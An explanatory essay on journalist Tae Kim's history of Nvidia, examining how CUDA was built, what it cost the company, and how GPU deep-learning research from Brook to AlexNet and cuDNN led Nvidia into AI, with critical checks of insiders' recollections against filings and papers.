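# Tae Kim's account of Nvidia's CUDA bet and its turn to deep learning

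## Tae Kim, his book and its sources

*The Nvidia Way: Jensen Huang and the Making of a Tech Giant* is a history of the American chip designer Nvidia by the journalist Tae Kim. W. W. Norton published it on December 10, 2024. Nvidia spent its first two decades selling graphics chips, mostly for computer games, and then became the main supplier of the chips companies use to train and run AI models. CUDA features prominently in Kim's explanation of the change. Nvidia announced this software platform in 2006 to let programmers run ordinary programs on its graphics chips. CUDA had few users for years. It now has 11 million developers, according to Peddie's *CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers* (2026).

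Jensen Huang founded Nvidia in 1993 with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem. He ran it until November 2026, when he resigned as chief executive and left the board, according to Nvidia. Kim did his interviews while Huang's reputation was near its height, which may have influenced what people told him.

### The author and the book

Kim came to the subject as a customer. In *Nvidia's Unique History and Culture*, a December 2024 interview for the technology channel Asianometry, he recalls building his own gaming PCs in the 1990s and later investing in Nvidia at a hedge fund. He has a history degree from Brown University and worked as a management consultant and investment analyst before moving into financial journalism. He wrote for Yahoo Finance and CNBC, was a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, and became a senior writer at Barron's. *Kim departs Barron's to write Nvidia Substack* (Roush,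 2026) reports that he left Barron's in February 2026 to write a newsletter, Key Context, and a second book.

The idea for the first book came from an editor at Norton, who sent Kim a cold email in May 2023 at the suggestion of Matthew Ball, a technology writer. Ball's praise later appeared in the book's publicity. Kim looked on Amazon for an existing history of Nvidia and found none. ChatGPT was then six months old, so everyone he would interview already knew how Nvidia's bet had turned out.

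Kim told the journalist Walt Hickey, in a December 2024 interview for the newsletter Numlock, that he completed the book in about a year. He found early employees through LinkedIn and then through one another, and some of them talked to him for four or five hours. In *THE NVIDIA WAY Is in Stores Now* (2024), Kim reports more than one hundred interviews, including with Huang and his two co-founders, the two original venture investors, early former employees, current executives and the heads of other technology companies.

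Kim's thesis is more about people than chips. "I found the defining characteristic wasn't the technology or innovation," he said in the interview that introduces Marketplace's *To understand Nvidia, take a look at its CEO and culture* (2024), an excerpt from the book. In his view, Nvidia had a culture of very long hours, blunt criticism and quick decisions, under a chief executive who understood the technology. He thinks this let the company spend its profits from games for years on products that had no market yet, so it was ready when deep learning created one.

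### GPUs, CPUs and neural networks

A central processing unit, or CPU, is a computer's general processor. It has a few cores, the parts that carry out instructions, and each core works quickly through long, varied lists of steps, including steps that depend on the previous result. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, began as a chip for drawing images. A 1,280 by 1,024 screen has about 1.3 million dots, so a game that redraws it sixty times a second has to set the color of a dot nearly 80 million times a second. Most of those colors do not depend on one another, so a chip can work out many at once. GPU designers therefore fill the chip with many simple arithmetic units, and accept that each one is slower and less versatile than a CPU core.

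The same hardware suits any job that splits up in this way. Inference blog's *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two lists of 1,048,576 numbers. A single CPU core would go down the lists pair by pair. The CUDA version starts 4,096 groups of 256 threads (small streams of work), with one thread for each pair of numbers. However, the program must first copy the lists to the graphics card and later copy the answer back. The approach also helps little when each step of a calculation needs the previous answer.

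Kim told Hickey that a GPU can spread work across "tens of thousands of cores" where a CPU has only four to eight. The comparison gets the idea across but exaggerates the GPU's advantage, because a GPU core is much simpler than a CPU core and some server CPUs on sale in 2024 had more than a hundred cores. The newsletter EC compares chips from the same period, with 512 cores on Nvidia's GTX 580 gaming card and four to eight on a comparable CPU.

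A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the common design, each unit of the network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function f. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ). The units form layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Deep learning uses networks with many layers.

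Training is the search for good weights. The programmer gives the network an example with a known answer, such as a photograph labeled "cat", and measures how far the output is from that answer. The training program then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Each weight w becomes w − η·(∂E/∂w), where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size.

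If a network has a single weight of 3, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 10, its output is 6. Its error, measured as the squared difference, is 16. The rate of change of the error with respect to the weight is −16, so a step size of 0.05 moves the weight to 3.8. The output is then 7.6 and the error falls to 5.76. Real training repeats this many times for millions of weights or more, using a huge number of examples, so nobody has to write rules for what a cat looks like. According to Nvidia's *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, the makers of AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, wrote no code specific to vision and trained it on about a million images.

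Training a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplication and addition, and most of the calculations within a layer can be done at the same time. That is why a chip designed to color pixels on a screen turned out to be good at it.

### Nvidia around 2005

None of this was part of Nvidia's business in 2005. The company was best known for its GeForce chips for PC gamers, which it sold mainly to companies that built graphics cards and computers. Its Quadro chips went into workstations for engineers, designers and film studios. It also sold supporting chips for PC motherboards and was working with Sony on the graphics chip for the PlayStation 3.

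Kim told Hickey that Nvidia had by then survived two or three near-bankruptcies and become the leader in 3D graphics for PCs. It still had a serious rival in ATI, a Canadian firm that the processor maker AMD bought in 2006. Nvidia was therefore betting money from gamers on CUDA, while a competitor could spend the same amount on better games hardware.

### What insiders' memories can establish

The best outside check on Kim comes from David Rosenthal, an early Nvidia engineer who worked with Priem on the architecture of its first chip. Rosenthal (2025), in *The Dawn Of Nvidia's Technology*, writes that Kim's account of the business side of those years is detailed and "matches my recollections". By his own reckoning, he was present for the first tenth of Nvidia's history, and he declines to comment on the rest. His agreement is good evidence, but it rests on his memory matching other people's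 after three decades, not on documents.

Rosenthal is less happy with Kim's account of the engineering. He thinks that neither Kim nor Steven Witt, who wrote a rival history, understood the reasons for the early technical innovations. For example, Kim describes a "resource manager", a layer of software that could imitate a hardware feature if the feature was missing or broken, and quotes an Nvidia veteran, Michael Hara, who called it "our secret sauce". Rosenthal does not dispute that, but he explains the design behind it. Application programs dealt only with "virtual objects" and could not detect whether hardware or software was doing the work, so Nvidia could change the chip underneath without breaking the programs. He can cite patents for this design in his and Priem's names, applied for in the mid-1990s. Kim's sources were right that the resource manager mattered but helped him less with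 why it worked. His account of CUDA may have the same weakness, since CUDA is also a piece of engineering.

Memory is a decent source on working life, particularly where several people agree. In the Marketplace excerpt, Geoff Ribar, a former finance chief, remembers a full parking lot at weekends, and Ian Siu, a director of materials, remembers colleagues with sleeping bags. There is little reason to doubt them. Some of Kim's material does not depend on memory. Kim (2024) writes in *Nvidia tangos with an activist hedge fund* that sales rose 7 percent and earnings fell 2 percent in the quarter that ended in January 2013, and anyone can check those figures in the filing.

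The most important question about CUDA is what Huang and his colleagues thought in 2006 that it would be for, and how likely they thought it was to succeed. Witnesses who speak in 2023 or 2024 know how it turned out, and will tend to remember the signs that pointed to that outcome. Adding more witnesses does not solve this, because they all know the outcome too. In a passage quoted in Principus' *Tae Kim*, Kim writes that Nvidia's culture "discourages looking back, whether at errors or successes". That makes the problem worse, because people with that habit are awkward sources for a history.

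People's recollections also change with the occasion. In Kim's excerpt, Siu speaks fondly of the camaraderie. Within two weeks of Huang's resignation, *Jensen Huang Once Threatened to Rip Off the Top of an Employee's Head* (Small, 2026) summarized a New York Times investigation into decades of graphic threats and insults to staff. Kim had acknowledged this side of Huang, and calls fear and anxiety Huang's favorite motivational tools. But his sources mostly presented the harshness as necessary for winning, and it is hard to tell how much they saw it that way in the 1990s and how much Nvidia's share price in 2024 influenced them.

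### What the book leaves out

The technology site Boiling Steam gave *The Nvidia Way* a mixed review. The reviewer, who had followed the same period closely, wrote that the early chapters feel "fairly accurate" but that the later ones have large gaps. ATI and AMD, which were close rivals of Nvidia for years, hardly appear, and neither does the Nvidia Shield, a line of gaming devices that found no market. The reviewer suspects that the book is favorable to Nvidia because Kim had favorable access to its people.

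The complaint about rivals counts most against Kim's thesis. To show that culture made Nvidia win, he needs to know what the losers were like and whether they lost for some other reason. The Chip Letter's *Happy 18th Birthday CUDA* reports that AMD lost more than $3 billion in each of fiscal 2007 and 2008, just as CUDA was getting started. A firm losing that much might have failed to match CUDA whatever its culture was. Intel had no such losses to explain its failure, having made more than $7 billion in profit in 2007. Kim does discuss Intel, contrasting its stops and starts in graphics and AI chips with Nvidia's persistence.

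Boiling Steam also faults the book for not discussing cryptocurrency mining, which drove much of the demand for GPUs in the late 2010s. Nvidia paid a fine to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for not telling investors how much mining had increased its gaming revenue. If the reviewer is right, Kim cannot have simply overlooked the subject, because he says he warned investors in 2022 about Nvidia's exposure to a change in how the cryptocurrency Ethereum works. But the reviewer goes too far in arguing that crypto vindicated CUDA before AI did. According to The Chip Letter, CUDA was the first choice of machine-learning researchers by 2012, several years before the boom that Boiling Steam describes.

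Other reviewers were kinder. getAbstract's *The Nvidia Saga* calls the book "extensively researched". Beaulieu, a management consultant writing for a trade site, praises Kim for not turning the story into a fairy tale, while Boiling Steam accuses him of doing almost exactly that. Both can be partly right. In the Marketplace excerpt, Kim is frank about the failures of Nvidia's first two chips and writes that the company "had gotten lucky twice before". Boiling Steam objects mainly to the chapters on the years after 2000, the period that includes CUDA. The chapters that explain Nvidia's place in AI therefore have less outside support than the earlier ones.

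Kim defends his account in *Tae's New Substack Launches TODAY*, where he says that he corroborated "multiple sources for every key event". He also says that early senior employees he had not interviewed later told him he got the story right, though they too were insiders. He calls himself "fully independent", meaning that he no longer has an employer. In 2022 he warned of weak fundamentals at Nvidia before its shares fell by half. But in December 2023, between Norton's email and the book's publication, he wrote a cover story that named Nvidia as one of the three best AI hardware stocks, and his newsletter promises to help readers profit from the AI buildout. None of this shows that he distorted the history, but his standing as an analyst rose with the company he was writing about, and his best sources were its people.

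### The CUDA story outside the book

Kim retold the story publicly mostly within a few weeks. His list on publication day includes an excerpt in Barron's and interviews with CNBC, the Wall Street Journal and the newsletter Stratechery, as well as the Asianometry conversation. The Marketplace excerpt of November 20, 2024 covers the 1990s, and the CNBC excerpt of December 5 covers restless shareholders in 2013. The Investor's Podcast's *TIP704* (2025), from March 6, discusses why Nvidia was winning in AI. An interview by Hila Weisberg (2026) in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* marked the Hebrew edition on July 9 and focuses on how Huang managed the company.

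Kim tells the CUDA story especially fully in the Numlock interview. In his account, Nvidia released CUDA in 2006, and it did not take off for "five or 10 years." Wall Street asked why Huang was hurting his gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the chips, for something hardly anyone used. Huang answered that computing would move to chips that divide the work among many cores, and he kept funding CUDA.

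This differs in emphasis from the book, as far as excerpts and reviews show. Boiling Steam reports that in the book the board, too, challenged Huang's long-term investments. Kim also writes in the book that Priem's and Malachowsky's skills were "essential" to Nvidia's early success, while in the interview he describes Huang as "the only one willing to invest" in CUDA and says he "just sees the stuff before it happens". In *Jensen Huang Resigns. Who Should Replace Him to Keep Nvidia Successful?* (2026), a newsletter post of November 12, Kim calls the Nvidia executive Ian Buck "the inventor of CUDA". These claims are compatible, since Buck could have invented what Huang funded, but together they would mean that at least two people had the vision.

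The accounts differ more widely over what anyone foresaw. In the Numlock version, Huang's 2006 prediction is about parallel computing in general. The publisher's description, carried by the library app Libby, says the book shows how Nvidia "saw the coming AI wave sooner than anyone else". That is a much stronger claim, since a chip designer could have been right about parallel computing without considering neural networks.

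## CUDA: what Nvidia built, what it cost and who used it

In the early 2000s, a scientist who wanted to calculate on a GPU had to write the calculation as a drawing task. The programming interfaces of the time worked with triangles, pixels and textures (the images that a game wraps around its objects) and had no command for plain arithmetic. To add two lists of numbers, the scientist stored each list as a texture, with numbers in place of colors. The program then told the chip to draw a rectangle with one pixel for each pair of numbers. It also supplied a small coloring routine that read the matching point in both textures and added the two values, so the pixels of the finished image held the sums. This could be fast, but it required a good knowledge of graphics, and longer calculations became very hard to write and correct.

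### From Brook to CUDA

Ian Buck, then a doctoral student at Stanford, worked with six colleagues on Brook, a language that let programmers use a GPU for computation without writing graphics code. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) describes the language, which added to the programming language C a few instructions for applying one operation to a whole stream of data. Brook's compiler (the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip) handled the graphics. The team tested Brook on five applications, including ray tracing, image segmentation and multiplying a table of numbers by a list. The Brook versions performed about as well as GPU code written by hand and ran up to seven times faster than CPU versions.

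Buck joined Nvidia in 2004. Bill Dally was then a Stanford professor and later became Nvidia's chief scientist. In Practical AI's *Artificial intelligence at NVIDIA*, a 2018 podcast interview, he says that Buck turned Brook into CUDA with others at Nvidia, including John Nickolls, who headed the computer architecture group. Dally also says that Nvidia hired him as a consultant in 2003 to help with its next big chip, particularly with the additions that made CUDA possible. If he has the year right, Nvidia was preparing the hardware before Buck arrived, and Kim's phrase "the inventor of CUDA" gives Buck too much credit.

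Dally was speaking fifteen years later and has a stake in the story, since he traces Brook to a project he led, though he is not one of the Brook paper's seven authors. An older document is consistent with his account. In slides for a French seminar, Baratault (2008) dates Nvidia's investment in GPU computing to 2004 and says the company hired specialists in PC processor architecture, in compilers for those processors and in supercomputer hardware.

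### How a CUDA program adds two lists

In CUDA, the programmer writes the step for one element of the list, c[i] = a[i] + b[i], and says how many threads should run it. Each thread works out which element is its own from the number of its group, called a block, and its position within the block:

i = block number × threads per block + position in block

If each block has 256 threads and counting starts from zero, the thread at position 5 of block 10 adds element 2,565. For exactly one million numbers, 3,906 blocks would leave out the last 64, so the programmer asks for 3,907. The last 192 threads then have nothing to add, so the program needs a line that stops any thread whose i is past the end of the list.

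The blocks do not depend on one another, so the chip can assign each waiting block to any processor with room. A larger chip runs more blocks at once and finishes sooner, with no change to the program. Nvidia (2007) advertised that a CUDA program would adapt to GPUs with more or fewer processors. A student could therefore write a program on a cheap card and later run it on an expensive one.

Threads in the same block can also share a small, fast memory and wait for one another. Adding up all the numbers in one list requires this, though adding two lists together does not. In a block of 256 threads, each thread puts one number into the shared memory. Then 128 threads each add a pair, 64 threads add those results in pairs, and so on until a single total is left after eight rounds. The threads have to wait between rounds, or some would read a number that another thread had not finished writing.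 With the drawing method, each round generally meant another pass through the card's slower main memory.

### The GeForce 8800 and CUDA's two birthdays

This required new hardware. Earlier Nvidia chips had one kind of unit for the corners of triangles and another for pixels. The GeForce 8800 replaced them with 128 identical cores that could do either job, or ordinary arithmetic. In its launch announcement, Nvidia (2006) also lists the shared memory, which it called the Parallel Data Cache, a separate driver for computing and a compiler for C. According to Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006), the new chips had 681 million transistors, twice as many as the previous ones, and the cards cost $449 and $599. Nvidia expected to sell the cards to keen gamers first. In a separate announcement on launch day, Nvidia (2006) presented the 8800 as part of "the definitive gaming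 platform".

That was November 8, 2006, which Nvidia and Kim treat as the start of CUDA. At first, only developers registered with Nvidia could get the programming tools. Nvidia (2007) released a public test version on February 16, 2007, which is why The Chip Letter counts CUDA's anniversaries from February. Version 1.0 followed later in 2007 and, according to its release notes, added support for two cheaper gaming cards, the GeForce 8600 and 8500.

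### What the bet cost

In Kim's account, CUDA hurt Nvidia's gross margin. Huang gave bigger numbers in March 2026, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He explained that developers write for machines that many people own, so Nvidia put CUDA on its GeForce cards "whether customers use it or not". Gamers would not pay extra for it, and Nvidia absorbed the cost. Huang said that CUDA raised the company's costs by 50 percent when its gross margin was 35 percent, which "consumed" the gross profit, and that Nvidia's market value fell from somewhere between $6 billion and $8 billion to about $1.5 billion.

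The arithmetic is consistent, since a company with a 35 percent margin spends $65 on goods it sells for $100, and if that cost rises by half, only $2.50 is left. But Nvidia reported record margins after CUDA chips went on sale. In the quarter when the 8800 was released, gross margin reached 44.2 percent (by a measure that leaves out some items), a record, according to a results statement that Jimmy 2004 posted on the hardware site TechPowerUp. For fiscal 2008, which ended in January 2008 and was the first full year with CUDA chips on sale, Nvidia reported a record annual margin of 45.6 percent, up 3.2 points.

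CUDA could still have added a smaller cost that those figures don't show, because the margin might have been higher without it. But it can hardly have raised costs by 50 percent across the business. Without such an increase, the fiscal 2008 margin would have been about 64 percent at the same prices, well above the record quarterly margin of 48.1 percent in Nvidia's *2011 annual report* (2011). Games also used most of the 8800's new circuitry, including all 128 cores.

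The fall came afterwards. These figures are from Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* (2010), its annual report to the US securities regulator.

| Fiscal year, ending in January | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.10 billion | $3.42 billion | $3.33 billion |
| Gross margin | 45.6% | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Research and development, share of revenue | 17% | 25% | 27% |
| Net profit or loss | +$798 million | −$30 million | −$68 million |
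| Value of $100 of Nvidia shares bought in January 2005 | $327 | $101 | $202 |
| The same for an index of US chip makers | $101 | $61 | $95 |

Nvidia attributes about 6 points of the 11.3-point drop in fiscal 2009 to faulty laptop chips. The chips were failing at unusual rates, apparently in part because of weak packaging materials, and the company set aside $196 million for repairs and replacements. It also wrote down about $50 million more unsold stock than the year before, which accounts for roughly another 1.5 points. Around 4 points remain, and the other causes Nvidia lists include stronger competition, lower prices and a shift by customers toward cheaper products. The recession made all of this worse. In the last quarter of the fiscal year, Nvidia's revenue was 60 percent lower than a year earlier (Nvidia, 2009).

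The laptop chips cost Nvidia a further $96 million in fiscal 2010, which cut its margin by nearly 3 points. Without that charge, the margin would have been about 38 percent, still well below that of fiscal 2008. Nvidia blames this gap on price pressure on its gaming and laptop chips and on weak corporate spending on workstations, where its margins were higher than in its other businesses.

Nvidia did not mention CUDA in its explanation for either year. That does not rule out CUDA as a factor, because the cost of the extra circuitry is included in the cost of every chip and not reported separately. But the chips already had the circuitry in fiscal 2008, when margins were at a record, so it cannot explain the fall by itself. It could have made the fall steeper, because Nvidia still had to cover the cost of a feature that gamers did not value after competition forced prices down. That might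 account for some of the remaining 4 points in fiscal 2009. CUDA did not prevent a recovery, however. Results carried by TechPowerUp show that margins rose from 29.4 percent in the quarter to January 2009 to 44.7 percent a year later, with CUDA still on Nvidia's chips.

Gross margin may be the wrong measure of CUDA's cost anyway, because it leaves out research and development, which includes the salaries of the people who wrote CUDA's compiler and libraries. Nvidia raised its research and development spending from $692 million in fiscal 2008 to $909 million in fiscal 2010 while its revenue shrank. Not all of the increase was for CUDA, since Nvidia was also developing mobile chips and the fiscal 2010 figure includes about $90 million from a buyback of employees' stock options. Still, The Chip Letter is probably right that CUDA was a material expense for a company that had earned less than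 $450 million in fiscal 2007.

Huang remembers the proportion of Nvidia's fall in value better than the amounts. In July 2007 the shares held by outside investors alone were worth $12.8 billion, according to Nvidia's *FY2008 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2008). In the crash that followed, the share price fell as low as $5.75. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2009) lists 542 million shares, so the company was then worth about $3.1 billion. Its value had fallen by at least three quarters, much as Huang remembers, but the low was twice the figure he gives. Chip makers' shares in general fell 40 percent in the year to January 2009 and Nvidia's fell 69 percent, so the recession does not explain the whole fall. The laptop chips may well explain some of the rest, since shareholders sued over them.

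He also calls the decision close to "an existential threat". The bet was expensive, but Nvidia was not about to fail, judging by its accounts. It ended its worst year with $1.26 billion in cash and securities, and its operations brought in $249 million in cash that year. It did cut about 360 jobs, which it said would let it keep investing in areas of growth.

### Finding users

Scientists could not use a CUDA card without knowing how to program it, so Nvidia, Huang recalls, "went to universities and wrote books and taught classes". By early 2009, Nvidia counted more than 25,000 CUDA developers and over 100 universities that taught parallel programming with CUDA. A year later it counted more than 300 universities. These are the company's own totals, and it presumably counted a university with one short course the same as one with a whole program. Researchers also needed software, and in November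 2009 Nvidia and its partners promised many new releases for GPU computing over the following months, according to Nvidia's *2009 Press Releases* (2009).

Nvidia's gaming cards helped attract users to CUDA. A laboratory could buy one for a few hundred dollars without applying for time on a supercomputer, and Huang points out that many researchers were gamers who built their own PCs. In 2007, Nvidia introduced the Tesla line for customers with larger budgets, with products ranging from a single processor card to a server.

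The first users had problems that were easy to split into parts. Nvidia's launch partners included Acceleware, whose software simulated electromagnetic fields for phone designers, and Headwave, which analyzed seismic surveys for oil and gas companies. In fiscal 2010 Nvidia announced a CUDA version of AMBER, which drug researchers use to simulate how molecules move. It calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance and repeats. Each step depends on the one before, but within a step the computer can process thousands of atoms at once.

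Buck and colleagues measured speedups of up to seven times in 2004. At CUDA's launch, Nvidia promised speeds up to 100 times those of "traditional approaches", and it says that AMBER ran up to 50 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU. The chips had improved a great deal since 2004, but Nvidia's figures are best cases, and a vendor has little reason to compare against a well-tuned CPU program. Even a tenfold gain would have been enough for many laboratories, given the price of the card.

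### What AMD and Intel offered

AMD also saw a use for GPUs outside games. The Associated Press noted at the 8800's launch that ATI, which AMD had just bought, offered similar processors. AMD announced its own programming interface, Close to Metal, in the same month as CUDA. Close to Metal gave programmers access to the chip's low-level instructions, which suited specialists but was much harder to learn than CUDA's version of C. AMD then offered Brook+, which it based on the Stanford language, so for a time both companies were promoting descendants of Buck's student project. AMD later turned to OpenCL, an open standard for chips from several makers. The first version of OpenCL dates from December 2008, although Huang remembers it as already existing when CUDA came out.

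Huang says the number of machines in use matters more than anything else about a computing platform. That helps explain why CUDA did better than specialized supercomputer chips, but not why it beat AMD, which also had millions of gaming cards in people's PCs. The more important difference was that Nvidia gave programmers a usable language early and stayed with it, while anyone who had started with AMD in 2006 faced repeated changes of tools. This fits Kim's emphasis on persistence, although AMD's heavy losses made persistence harder to afford.

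Intel responded with Larrabee, a planned graphics chip made of many small cores from the same family as its PC processors, so that programmers could keep their familiar tools. Intel gave up on selling it as a graphics card in December 2009. Intel did more damage to Nvidia with a lawsuit, filed in February 2009, over a license for the supporting chips that Nvidia sold for PCs with Intel processors. Nvidia stopped planning such chips for Intel's newest designs. That business brought in $872 million in fiscal 2010, about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue. By then, Nvidia had a pressing reason to look for customers beyond the PC, regardless of what Huang had believed in 2006.

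### What Nvidia said CUDA was for

In the launch announcement, Nvidia named product design, data analysis, technical computing and game physics as uses for CUDA, and its partners added seismic surveys, biomedical imaging and models of oil reservoirs. When Nvidia announced the public test version in February 2007, it listed oil and gas exploration, bioscience and financial modeling. In its annual reports for fiscal 2009 and 2010, it listed molecular dynamics, image processing, medical image reconstruction and the pricing of financial risk. The fiscal 2010 report also named five consumer programs, mostly for editing or converting video. Nvidia expected its next chip design, Fermi, to bring gains in ray tracing, physics simulation, engineering analysis, sorting and search.

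None of these lists includes neural networks. "Data analysis" could cover them, but the phrase is too broad to show that they were meant. Two researchers had published a neural network that ran on an ATI graphics card in 2004, so the idea was already available.

In 2006, people inside and outside Nvidia held the broader expectation that graphics chips would take on other work. Michael Hara, by then Nvidia's head of investor relations, told the Associated Press that the 8800 was "opening up beyond gaming markets". In the same article, Dean McCarron, an analyst at Mercury Research, predicted that graphics chips would become more general-purpose and that there would be no going back. He was thinking of X-ray images and geophysical data. In its 2011 annual report, Nvidia gave energy efficiency as the reason for its decision "half a decade ago" to build parallel processors, saying it had expected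 electricity to limit the number of computers in large data centers.

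## AlexNet and Nvidia's turn to AI data centers

While Nvidia was selling CUDA to oil companies and drug researchers, a few computer scientists were already training neural networks on graphics cards. Most had no help from Nvidia beyond the hardware and, later, CUDA.

### Neural networks on GPUs before 2012

The 2004 network on an ATI card was part of a program for finding text in images, and The Chip Letter reports a 20-fold speedup. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2006), in *Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms*, trained a small two-layer network on a GPU more than three times as fast as a Pentium 4 could. They rejected several other kinds of machine learning because those methods read from memory too often. Ian Buck, the second author, was already at Nvidia when the group presented this work in 2005. So at least one of the people building CUDA knew from his own research that neural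 networks suited a GPU, although Nvidia left them off its lists of uses.

Patrice Simard of Microsoft Research also worked on the next attempt, described in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006). Convolutional networks are the type that later won the ImageNet contest. Each unit looks at a small patch of the image, and units looking at different patches share the same weights. The Microsoft group copied every patch into its own row of a large table (a 5-by-5 patch becomes a row of 25 numbers), which turned the whole layer into one multiplication of two tables. This wastes memory because neighboring patches overlap, but GPUs are very good at multiplying tables. CUDA was not yet available, so the group had to write the program as a drawing task. It ran about four times as fast as the CPU version, according to The Chip Letter.

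Andrew Ng's group at Stanford got much larger gains once CUDA existed. *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reports cutting the training time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. It gives a speedup of up to 70 times over a dual-core CPU, although one version of the abstract says 55. In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used a GPU to train networks for handwritten digit recognition about 40 times faster than on a CPU. Their 2011 convolutional networks ran up to 60 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU and won several image-recognition contests before AlexNet entered one.

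These speedups can't be compared directly, since each group used a different network and CPU baseline. But anyone reading the literature in 2011 could have seen that GPUs made neural networks much faster. Apart from Buck, none of these researchers worked for Nvidia, and the company did not always notice them. Around 2009, Nvidia sometimes did not answer emails from Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer at the University of Toronto, according to *Book review*, an online review of Stephen Witt's history of the company.

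### AlexNet

Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet with another student, Ilya Sutskever. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights in eight layers. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost about $500 each when new. The network was too large for one card's memory, so they put half of it on each.

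The ImageNet contest ranked programs by top-5 error. A program named five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as wrong only if the correct category was not among them. This leniency suits photographs that show more than one thing, and random guessing would still be wrong 99.5 percent of the time. The Toronto entry was wrong on 15.3 percent of the test photographs and the runner-up on 26.2 percent. The Toronto team averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error of 18.2 percent on a separate set of photographs, so it would probably have won comfortably too.

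One of AlexNet's last layers shows why the cards helped. It has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and Krizhevsky trained on 128 photographs at a time. Each output is a sum of 4,096 products, one for each input and its weight. The layer therefore needs:

4,096 outputs × 128 photographs = 524,288 sums

524,288 sums × 4,096 products = 2,147,483,648 multiplications

None of the sums depends on another, so the card can work on thousands of them at once. A CPU core doing one multiplication and one addition at a time, three billion times a second, would take about 0.7 seconds. A GTX 580 at its theoretical top speed would take less than 3 milliseconds. The real gap was smaller, because CPU cores can do several multiplications at once and GPUs rarely reach their top speed.

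Training on 128 photographs at once also reduces how often the card has to read from memory. The layer has 16.8 million weights, and fetching a number from memory takes much longer than multiplying it. The card can use each weight for all 128 photographs instead of fetching it again for each one.

AlexNet relied on Nvidia's cards and CUDA, but the Toronto group had to write the neural-network routines itself. The original program has roughly 6,000 lines of CUDA code.

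Kim tells this story in the *What's Your Problem?* podcast interview *NVIDIA* (2025). He says the breakthrough was using GPUs "for the first time", but that had happened at least eight years earlier. He also says the Toronto researchers got the power of 2,000 CPUs from 12 GPUs. They had two GPUs, and the comparison comes from a different project.

### Twelve GPUs and 2,000 CPUs

Nvidia itself got into deep learning through that project. Bill Dally, its chief scientist, recalls in the Practical AI interview that he had breakfast with Ng, a Stanford colleague, "probably in 2010 or early 2011". Ng was then working at Google on a very large network that learned to recognize cats in online videos. Dally told him that he should be using GPUs, then assigned Bryan Catanzaro, a programming-language researcher at Nvidia who was interested in deep learning, to move Ng's network onto them. Catanzaro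 finished his doctorate in 2011, so he can't have started this work much before then.

Ng already knew that GPUs could train neural networks, having published on it in 2009. His problem was that the Google network was too large for any single graphics card to hold. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes the network, which had a billion connections and trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores.

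Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) solved this in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* by splitting the network among many cards. Ng and Catanzaro were co-authors, and the group thanks Dally for his advice. The main difficulty was communication between servers. A GPU could compute changes to 250 million weights in milliseconds per image, but copying those weights to another machine over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds. The group therefore connected its servers with InfiniBand, a faster network used in supercomputers. At InfiniBand's top speed, the same copy would take about a seventh of a second.

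With three servers of four GPUs each, the group could train a network as large as Google's in a couple of days, so Huang's figure of 12 GPUs is correct. His figure of 2,000 CPUs does not appear in the paper, which gives 1,000 machines and 16,000 cores, but it would be right if each machine had two eight-core processors. Dally remembers 48 GPUs replacing 16,000 CPUs. He probably mistook cores for CPUs, and the group did not test a system with 48 GPUs.

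Taken literally, Huang's comparison means one GPU was equivalent to 167 CPUs, a far higher ratio than in any of the earlier experiments. But the group did not run the two systems side by side. It had newer chips and a much faster network than Google's cluster, and it slightly changed the neural network's design to run well on GPUs. The result is still impressive for its low cost, and The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) presented it as good news for institutions that could not afford a system like Google's.

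Huang's order of events is less reliable than his count of GPUs. His 2016 account for Nvidia puts the work with Ng before AlexNet and "the fireworks". But Coates and colleagues published the result of that work in June 2013 and cited AlexNet as an earlier paper, though the collaboration may have begun before AlexNet.

The paper also gave Nvidia a reason to hesitate. Using all 16 of its servers, the group trained a network with 11 billion weights, about six times as many as in its copy of Google's network. The best face-detecting unit in the larger network was right 86.5 percent of the time, against 88.2 percent in the smaller one. The larger network was also slightly worse at detecting cats. AlexNet was good evidence that researchers would want a few GPUs each, but in 2013 it was much harder to argue that anyone would want thousands.

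### cuDNN and Huang's decision

Writing fast neural-network code for a GPU was hard even for specialists. The first version by Coates and colleagues did about 300 billion calculations a second on chips capable of more than a trillion. After they reorganized the work into multiplications of large tables, their main routines reached between 702 and 885 billion. Every laboratory that wanted this speed would have had to repeat the effort, and probably again for the next chip. They suggested packaging such routines as a library for other researchers.

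Catanzaro had already started one. In *Working AI*, a 2019 profile, he says that the paper with Ng attracted "a lot of attention" at Nvidia, which turned his small research library into a product, cuDNN. He mentions no opposition, but Witt does. In *The Tech World's Oppenheimer*, Air Mail's review of Witt's book, Nvidia's software team "panned" the prototype when Catanzaro presented it in early 2013. According to the review, Catanzaro then appealed to Huang, who quickly taught himself the subject, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and made it Nvidia's top priority.

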